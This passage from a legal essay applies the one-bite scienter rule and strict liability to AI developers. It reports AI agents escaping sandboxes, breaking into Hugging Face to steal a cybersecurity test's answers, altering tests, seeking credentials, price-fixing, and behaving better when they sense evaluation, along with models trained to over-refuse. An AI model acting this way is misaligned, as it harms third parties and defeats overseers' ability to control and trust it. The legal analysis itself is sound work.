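Section 509 requires knowledge about the particular animal, so a bite by one dog does not give its keeper notice that a litter-mate is dangerous. The four incidents involved four different models, and a developer could argue that what it learned about one did not apply to the next. Anthropic has some evidence for this argument, since *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the newer Mythos 5.2 was less prone to escape from sandboxes in Anthropic's controlled tests.

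But a claimant injured by Mythos 5.2 would not need to rely on what Anthropic knew about Mythos 5. Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.2, and if it saw even a few escapes, it has reason to know that this model escapes, just as the owner of a dog that bites less often than its litter-mate still knows that the dog bites.

The older model's record matters more if the developer has not tested the new one, or if the new one passes its tests. A court might then look at how the developer made the new model. A version made by training the old one further is like the same dog after obedience classes, while one trained from scratch is more like a new dog. Even then, one company's methods may produce the same fault repeatedly. In Anthropic's recreated incident, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful action about 30% of the time, though this was much less often than Mythos 5.

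Whether a dangerous tendency appears to have gone also depends on what is measured. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that recent Claude models still reached outside their sandboxes in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. They resemble a dog that still jumps the fence but seldom bites anyone. The newer models still have the dangerous tendency if it is defined as getting out, but have mostly lost it if it is defined as what they do once they are out. Simple precautions, such as telling the model about the sandbox and its rules, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%. These precautions are more like a better lead than a better temperament, and a keeper with scienter cannot rely on a better lead as a defence.

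A model may also score well only because it recognised the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts contained internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. An owner who suspects that his dog behaves only when the trainer is watching still has reason to know that the dog is dangerous.

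### When rival models do the same

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its models' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company spokesperson said the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Under §509, this argument would be the start of the defence that protected the ram's owner in *Rhodes*.

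Whether a model's behavior is abnormal would depend largely on which models count as its class, and any model is normal if the class is narrow enough. Suppose every leading model sometimes cheats on its tasks, the best in one run out of a hundred and the worst in more than half. If the class is all leading models, some cheating is normal, and cheating in most runs looks abnormal. But the Restatement compares a bull with other bulls, not with cows, so if the worst model is a fast, cheap one, its developer could ask a court to compare it only with other fast, cheap models.

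Published comparisons of models would also affect what developers know. On a natural reading of §509, the keeper must have reason to know that the tendency is abnormal, so a developer needs some information about its rivals' models as well as its own. A company that had privately measured a cheating rate of 60% might honestly believe that other companies' rates were similar, but it would struggle to claim this once someone had published those rates. If other developers reduce cheating in their models, an unchanged model may become abnormal.

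In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, a negligence claim would go to the jury even without further evidence of carelessness. This standard does not depend on what rival models do, so a break-in would qualify even if every model on the market were capable of one.

### From cheating to break-ins

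Suppose a developer knows that its model cheats, for instance by altering the tests meant to check its work, and the model then breaks into another company's systems. Strict liability covers only harm that results from the known tendency, so the victim has to show that the tendency to cheat led to the break-in.

In the Hugging Face case, the agents seem to have broken in to cheat on a cybersecurity test. California alleges that about 700 of them attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's investigation indicated they were trying to get the test's answers. The break-in was an example of a known tendency if OpenAI already knew that its models "get answers by any means they can find", but the connection is weaker if it knew only that they "tamper with tests inside the sandbox".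 The broader description would be fair if the models had often ignored explicit limits, but not if they had only taken shortcuts that nobody had ruled out.

Anthropic's account of its own incidents would help a claimant, because it treats them as more severe cases of failings it had already identified. The keeper of a dog that nips is liable if it later mauls someone, provided the mauling comes from the same tendency. The earlier behaviour still has to resemble the later harm. Mythos Preview's search for credentials is a plausible forerunner of a break-in, but Fable 5's price-fixing has little in common with one, except that in both cases a model reasoned its way to an excuse.

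### Knowledge in actual lawsuits

Claimants already argue about what AI developers knew, but under other legal theories. *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California court in August 2025, is among the first major batch of tort suits over AI models, Ramakrishnan notes. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide plead strict product liability and negligence, among other claims. They allege that OpenAI rushed the safety testing of the model their son used. OpenAI answers that the model passed its tests before release.

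Neither point would settle a claim under the scienter rule. Rushed testing suggests that OpenAI failed to find something out, which fits "should have known" better than "reason to know". A successful test does not rule out knowledge from other warnings. The parents allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged hundreds of their son's messages for self-harm. If so, OpenAI had information about his state of mind, but not necessarily about how the model would respond to it. The parents may not need to satisfy that rule, because California's strict liability for failure to warn covers risks that a manufacturer could have known about from the best scientific knowledge of the time.

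In a Florida lawsuit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI responds that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That may be a good answer to a negligence claim, but under §509 a dog's keeper does not need to know whom the dog will bite. The issue would be whether OpenAI had reason to know that ChatGPT tended to encourage violent users. Florida's attorney general has separately sued OpenAI for negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation, public nuisance and deceptive practices (PPC Land, 2026).

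California's suit over the Hugging Face attack pleads unfair competition and public nuisance. It seeks court orders, civil penalties and the surrender of profits, not damages for an injured claimant. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. If OpenAI ignored the signs, it had information that gave it reason to know, whereas if it missed them, it may only have been careless. According to the state, OpenAI says it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

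According to Xinhua, the state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. Any incidents OpenAI knew about before July would be strong evidence that it had notice of the danger, while those it discovered afterwards could give notice only for later accidents.

A non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued OpenAI in September over the same break-in. The suit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The claim rests on California's computer crime statute, which applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access to a computer system without permission or causes such access. This appears to require knowing about the access itself,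 whereas §509 requires only knowing of a tendency.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the nonprofit also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which stops a developer from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A dog's keeper cannot blame the dog either, but the claimant still has to prove what the keeper knew. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". No court appears to have ruled yet on what OpenAI knew, in this case, in California's or in *Raine*.

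## Whether liability that depends on knowledge makes developers safer

If a developer is strictly liable only for dangers it knows about, it has a reason not to look for them. Dog owners have the same reason, but it matters less because a dangerous dog usually growls or lunges where other people can see it. Some dangerous tendencies of AI models may show up only in tests the developer runs. Ramakrishnan thinks learning about such risks may be the most urgent task in governing frontier AI, and points out that society relies heavily on developers to do it.

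Companies in other fields already have reason to worry that what they learn will be used against them in court. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites evidence from cyber insurance that firms suppress investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* reports that plaintiffs in lawsuits Meta lost used the company's own research to show what it had learned internally. The article also reports growing concern that firms may cut back on sensitive research.

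### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 10% chance of having a dangerous propensity, which would cause $100 million of harm. A test costs $1 million and finds the propensity 80% of the time if it is there. A fix costs $10 million and removes 90% of the harm.

I make several assumptions to simplify the calculation. The developer cares only about its own expected costs, can pay any judgment, and fixes whatever it finds. The test raises no false alarms, and the developer has no other warning. Victims can always prove that the model hurt them, and the courts accept that the propensity is abnormal for the model's class.

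Without a test, the expected harm is 10% of $100 million, or $10 million. With a test, there is an 8% chance that the developer finds the propensity and a 2% chance that the model has it and the test misses it. The average costs are then:

- $1 million for the test;
- $0.8 million for the fix (8% of $10 million);
- $0.8 million for the harm that remains after the fix (8% of $10 million);
- $2 million for harm from a propensity that the test missed (2% of $100 million).

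These add up to $4.6 million, so testing saves society $5.4 million on average. Whether testing also saves the developer money depends on which of these costs the law makes the developer pay.

| Rule | Developer does not test | Developer tests |
|---|---|---|
| Scienter rule alone | $0 | $2.6m |
| Strict liability from the start | $10m | $4.6m |
| Negligence alone, if failing to test is careless | $10m | $1.8m |
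| Negligence with the scienter rule on top | $10m | $2.6m |

Under the scienter rule alone, a developer that does not test pays nothing because it does not know of the danger. A developer that tests pays for the test, the fix and the remaining harm, since it now knows of the danger and the fix is no defence. Strict liability from the start makes the developer pay every cost on the list, so its cheapest choice is also the cheapest for society. Under negligence alone, a developer that tests and fixes has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the remaining harm. Adding the scienter rule makes it pay for that harm too, which raises its total cost from $1.8 million to $2.6 million.

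The $10 million in the negligence rows also assumes that victims can prove the carelessness caused their injuries, as they normally must. Here that means proving that a test would have prevented the injury. In this example the test and the fix together would have prevented a given injury 72% of the time (80% of 90%), which is enough if the victim must show that prevention was more likely than not. If the test caught the propensity only half the time, the figure would fall to 45%, and the developer could skip a worthwhile test without owing damages. Nobody would know the true percentages in a real case. Ramakrishnan expects courts to relax the requirement to prove causation, as they do when a manufacturer fails to give a warning and the victim cannot prove that he would have heeded it.

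The zero in the first row is too low for a real developer. Users complain, employees notice problems, and customers may refuse to buy an untested model. A developer that skips a test because it fears the result may already have reason to know of the danger. The zero also applies only until the developer has some warning, and the first accident provides one. This limit protects people less from models than from dogs, because thousands of copies of a model can do the same harm on the same day.

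### Why strict liability is only a partial cure

The table seems to favour dropping the knowledge requirement. Ramakrishnan was open to something like that in 2024. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) warned that negligence liability could discourage companies from investigating or documenting risks, and listed strict liability for some risks among the remedies. By 2026 Ramakrishnan thought strict liability would solve the problem only partly, at most. He compares it with negligence, not with the one-bite rule, but his reasons imply that developers would have some motive to stay ignorant even if liability no longer depended on knowledge.

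One reason is punitive damages. Evidence that a company knew of a danger can support them under any liability rule, and it may also lead juries to award more for pain and suffering. In the illustration, punitive damages would have to reach nearly seven times the compensation before testing cost the developer more than it saved under strict liability. By comparison, Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) describes an award of $6 million in litigation against Meta, half of it punitive. But the illustration assumes that a fix exists. If there is none and the developer means to release the model anyway, testing can only cost it money, because it pays for the harm either way and the results could add punitive damages.

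Strict liability can also strengthen the motive to avoid evidence of causation. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights or keep the model on its own servers, where it can log how people use it. If a criminal uses a published copy in a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to show which model he used. The developer benefits from that under either rule, but under negligence it also risks a jury finding that it was careless to choose the riskier kind of release. In the illustration, testing is no longer worthwhile for the developer if victims can trace the harm to the model less than 25% of the time under strict liability, compared with 18% under negligence alone.

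His other main reason concerns harm too large for the developer to pay for. Suppose a company with assets of less than $1 trillion can release a model in one of two ways. The first carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage. The second is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, the company loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, it might survive by persuading a jury that it was careful, which gives it a reason to avoid the larger risk.

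Another example, in a footnote, supports him less fully. A developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. It can spend $10 million to cut the chance to 1%, $50 million to cut it to 0.5%, or $200 million to cut it to 0.1%. Under strict liability it can lose no more than its $5 billion, so its precautions and expected losses together come to $60 million for the cheapest option, $75 million for the middle one and $205 million for the most expensive. It picks the cheapest, although the most expensive would reduce the expected harm to other people by a further $1.8 billion.

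Ramakrishnan argues that negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt better precautions. He is right about the middle level of precautions, which cost the developer only $50 million if a jury accepts them as reasonable care. But if juries insist on the best precautions, the developer saves $140 million on average by choosing the cheapest and risking bankruptcy. On his figures, negligence does better than strict liability, but it cannot make the best precautions worth buying for the developer.

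The scienter rule has both problems. A developer isn't liable for a danger it doesn't know about. If it knows of a catastrophic danger, it is strictly liable for it, so it has no more reason to prefer the smaller disaster than the company in the trillion-dollar example does.

### Weil's case for dropping the knowledge requirement

Weil would treat frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, the legal category for activities such as blasting and storing explosives that remain very risky however careful people are. Van der Merwe and colleagues also put keeping wild animals in this category. Under Weil's proposal, a victim would have to prove that the developer's model caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless or had any warning, so the first victim would recover on the same terms as later ones.

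In a July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, Weil argues that negligence cannot do this. Ramakrishnan quotes him as arguing that some failures come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. In those cases, Weil argues, negligence law "has no purchase" because a court cannot name a reasonable precaution that the developer should have taken.

Ramakrishnan replies that the release itself can be the careless act. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites Lord Reid's remark in a 1951 English case that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there at all. He found no AI developer that had defended a lawsuit by pleading that its model's dangerous behaviour was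 impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all pleaded reasonable care instead, and Ramakrishnan thinks pleading impossibility would invite punitive damages.

He has the stronger argument about what the law allows. But a drug too harmful for anyone is an easy case, and most models are useful to many people. A jury would have to weigh those benefits against a danger that, on Weil's assumption, nobody could have measured beforehand, so victims might lose many such cases even though the law permits them to win.

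Strict liability could make developers too cautious, because they would pay for all the harm their models do while receiving only part of the benefit. One of Ramakrishnan's examples is a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer to harm themselves, it might train the model to refuse far more often than is good for the public. To address this, Weil proposes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) to subsidise the kinds of AI development that benefit others. Ramakrishnan objects that even a heavily subsidised developer would save money by having the model refuse. Only a subsidy for particular answers would change that, and he doubts that anyone could administer one.

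Courts may not accept Weil's classification. The Third Restatement excludes activities in common usage, and frontier development may come to seem common as more companies take it up. Courts have also generally refused to apply the classification to sellers of dangerous things, such as guns, as opposed to their users. That objection is weaker when a developer runs the model itself, as OpenAI did in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, uses that incident to argue for strict liability, but concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage, not of stolen data or lost money.

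### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

Ramakrishnan would keep the negligence standard but make negligence easier to prove. He would let juries infer carelessness when an AI behaves in a way that resembles a crime or has another serious malfunction, such as encouraging a user to kill himself. His proposal builds on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine for accidents of a kind that normally result from carelessness.

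The victim would have to prove the injury, the malfunction and the link between them. Even the first victim could win without showing that the developer had any warning, but the developer could still avoid liability by persuading the jury that it had been careful. In a stronger version of the proposal, the developer would lose unless it proved it had been careful. Either version gives a developer a reason to test and keep records, since it would otherwise have little evidence to show the jury. However, the same records could reveal what it knew.

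The effect on safety depends heavily on what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan considers defining it as behaviour that violates the developer's own specific intentions. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, rejects a similar test in product liability because it creates what he calls a perfection tax. If every lapse by a safeguard counts as a malfunction, installing the safeguard exposes the developer to extra liability. He would ask whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than properly warned consumers would expect. Ramakrishnan also offers a test based on society's safety expectations, which avoids most of this problem. Both men are reporters for the American Law Institute's project on physical harm caused by AI, described in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, so they may influence what courts adopt.

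### A bill for catastrophes only

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model state law called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The act would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. It covers companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and control a general-purpose model capable of causing a catastrophe. It exempts unaffiliated deployers, users and universities.

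Under the bill, a victim would not have to prove carelessness, a defect or any warning. He would have to prove that a covered model caused catastrophic harm, which means at least one of the following:

- 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

The developer would be liable for the first such catastrophe. But the $100 million of harm in the illustration is well below the property threshold. Unless that harm included enough deaths, injuries or disrupted infrastructure, the victims would have to rely on negligence or another existing claim. The property threshold applies to the total damage over a year, so early victims might not know for months whether the bill covered them.

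The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that the bill would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before releasing them. That is plausible for a disaster costing $2 billion, which a large developer could pay for. The argument is weaker for much larger disasters because of Ramakrishnan's insolvency problem, and the bill does not require developers to carry insurance.

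The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes Weil's broader plan as a combination of strict liability, insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours strict but limited liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. A limit makes liability easier to insure, but someone else has to bear any harm above the limit.

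### The case for keeping a knowledge trigger

The best argument for a knowledge trigger is that it spares useful systems that have shown no sign of danger. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) warns against holding every AI system to the strict liability that the law imposes on lion tamers. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, also argue that different uses of AI and different kinds of harm call for different rules. Under a knowledge trigger, courts distinguish between systems by evidence of danger, so they do not have to decide in advance whether to treat a whole technology like a wild animal or a domestic one.

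Suppose the model in the illustration would earn its developer $4 million and bring other people $20 million in benefits. Under strict liability from the start, the developer would expect to pay $4.6 million even if it tested the model, so it would abandon it. Under negligence combined with the scienter rule, it would expect to pay $2.6 million and would go ahead. Society would be $19.4 million better off after the costs of testing, fixing and harm. But the victims of dangers that the test missed would bear $2 million of those costs, and they might reasonably object to paying for everyone else's benefit.

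This argument works only if negligence liability applies alongside the scienter rule, as it now does for dogs in New York. A developer that never looked for dangers is then liable for negligence, while the scienter rule covers one that looked, found a danger and released the model anyway. The second developer may have acted reasonably, but it chose to expose other people to a danger it knew about. In the illustration, paying for the remaining harm costs it $0.8 million on average, far too little to make ignorance the better choice.

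The combination still discourages tests that courts do not require. Suppose the first test finds nothing, and a different kind of test, also costing $1 million, would catch 80% of the dangers the first one missed. The second test is worth doing because it would save society about $0.4 million on average. But if no court would find the developer careless for stopping after one test, the developer pays nothing if it stops and expects to pay about $1.35 million if it runs the second. If it were strictly liable from the start, it would run the second test, because doing so would cut its expected costs from about $2.2 million to $1.8 million.

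### Repairing the incentive

Courts could apply the stricter "should know" standard to developers. In the illustration, a developer that skipped the test would be liable for up to $10 million, while one that ran it would still pay $2.6 million. This works much like combining negligence with the scienter rule, because a court has to decide which tests a reasonable developer would have run. The standard therefore has the same weakness with new kinds of test, such as the security exercise that Anthropic had never tried before the break-ins.

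Legislators could instead require testing, but simply requiring a test would not be enough, because a developer could use one designed to find little. Under the scienter rule alone, a $1 million test that catches the propensity only one time in ten costs the developer $1.2 million on average, less than half the cost of the good test.

van der Merwe and colleagues suggested that the law could also treat investigating and documenting risks as evidence of care. That would help a developer accused of negligence, but not one facing a scienter claim, because care is no defence to it.

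Ramakrishnan discusses extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm, or that do not employ independent evaluators. He adds that directors could be personally liable for catastrophic harm if the company had not used such evaluators. These penalties would apply only after a victim had established that the developer was liable. Under the scienter rule alone, a developer that had avoided all knowledge would escape them, so they also need to be combined with negligence or strict liability.

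Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully remove the motive to avoid evidence. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks, and must give government officials or independent experts the power to check that developers do this properly before anyone is hurt. Such a system would work well with liability that depends on knowledge, because an outside evaluator who reported a danger to the developer would give it reason to know of the danger, whether or not it had wanted to find out.
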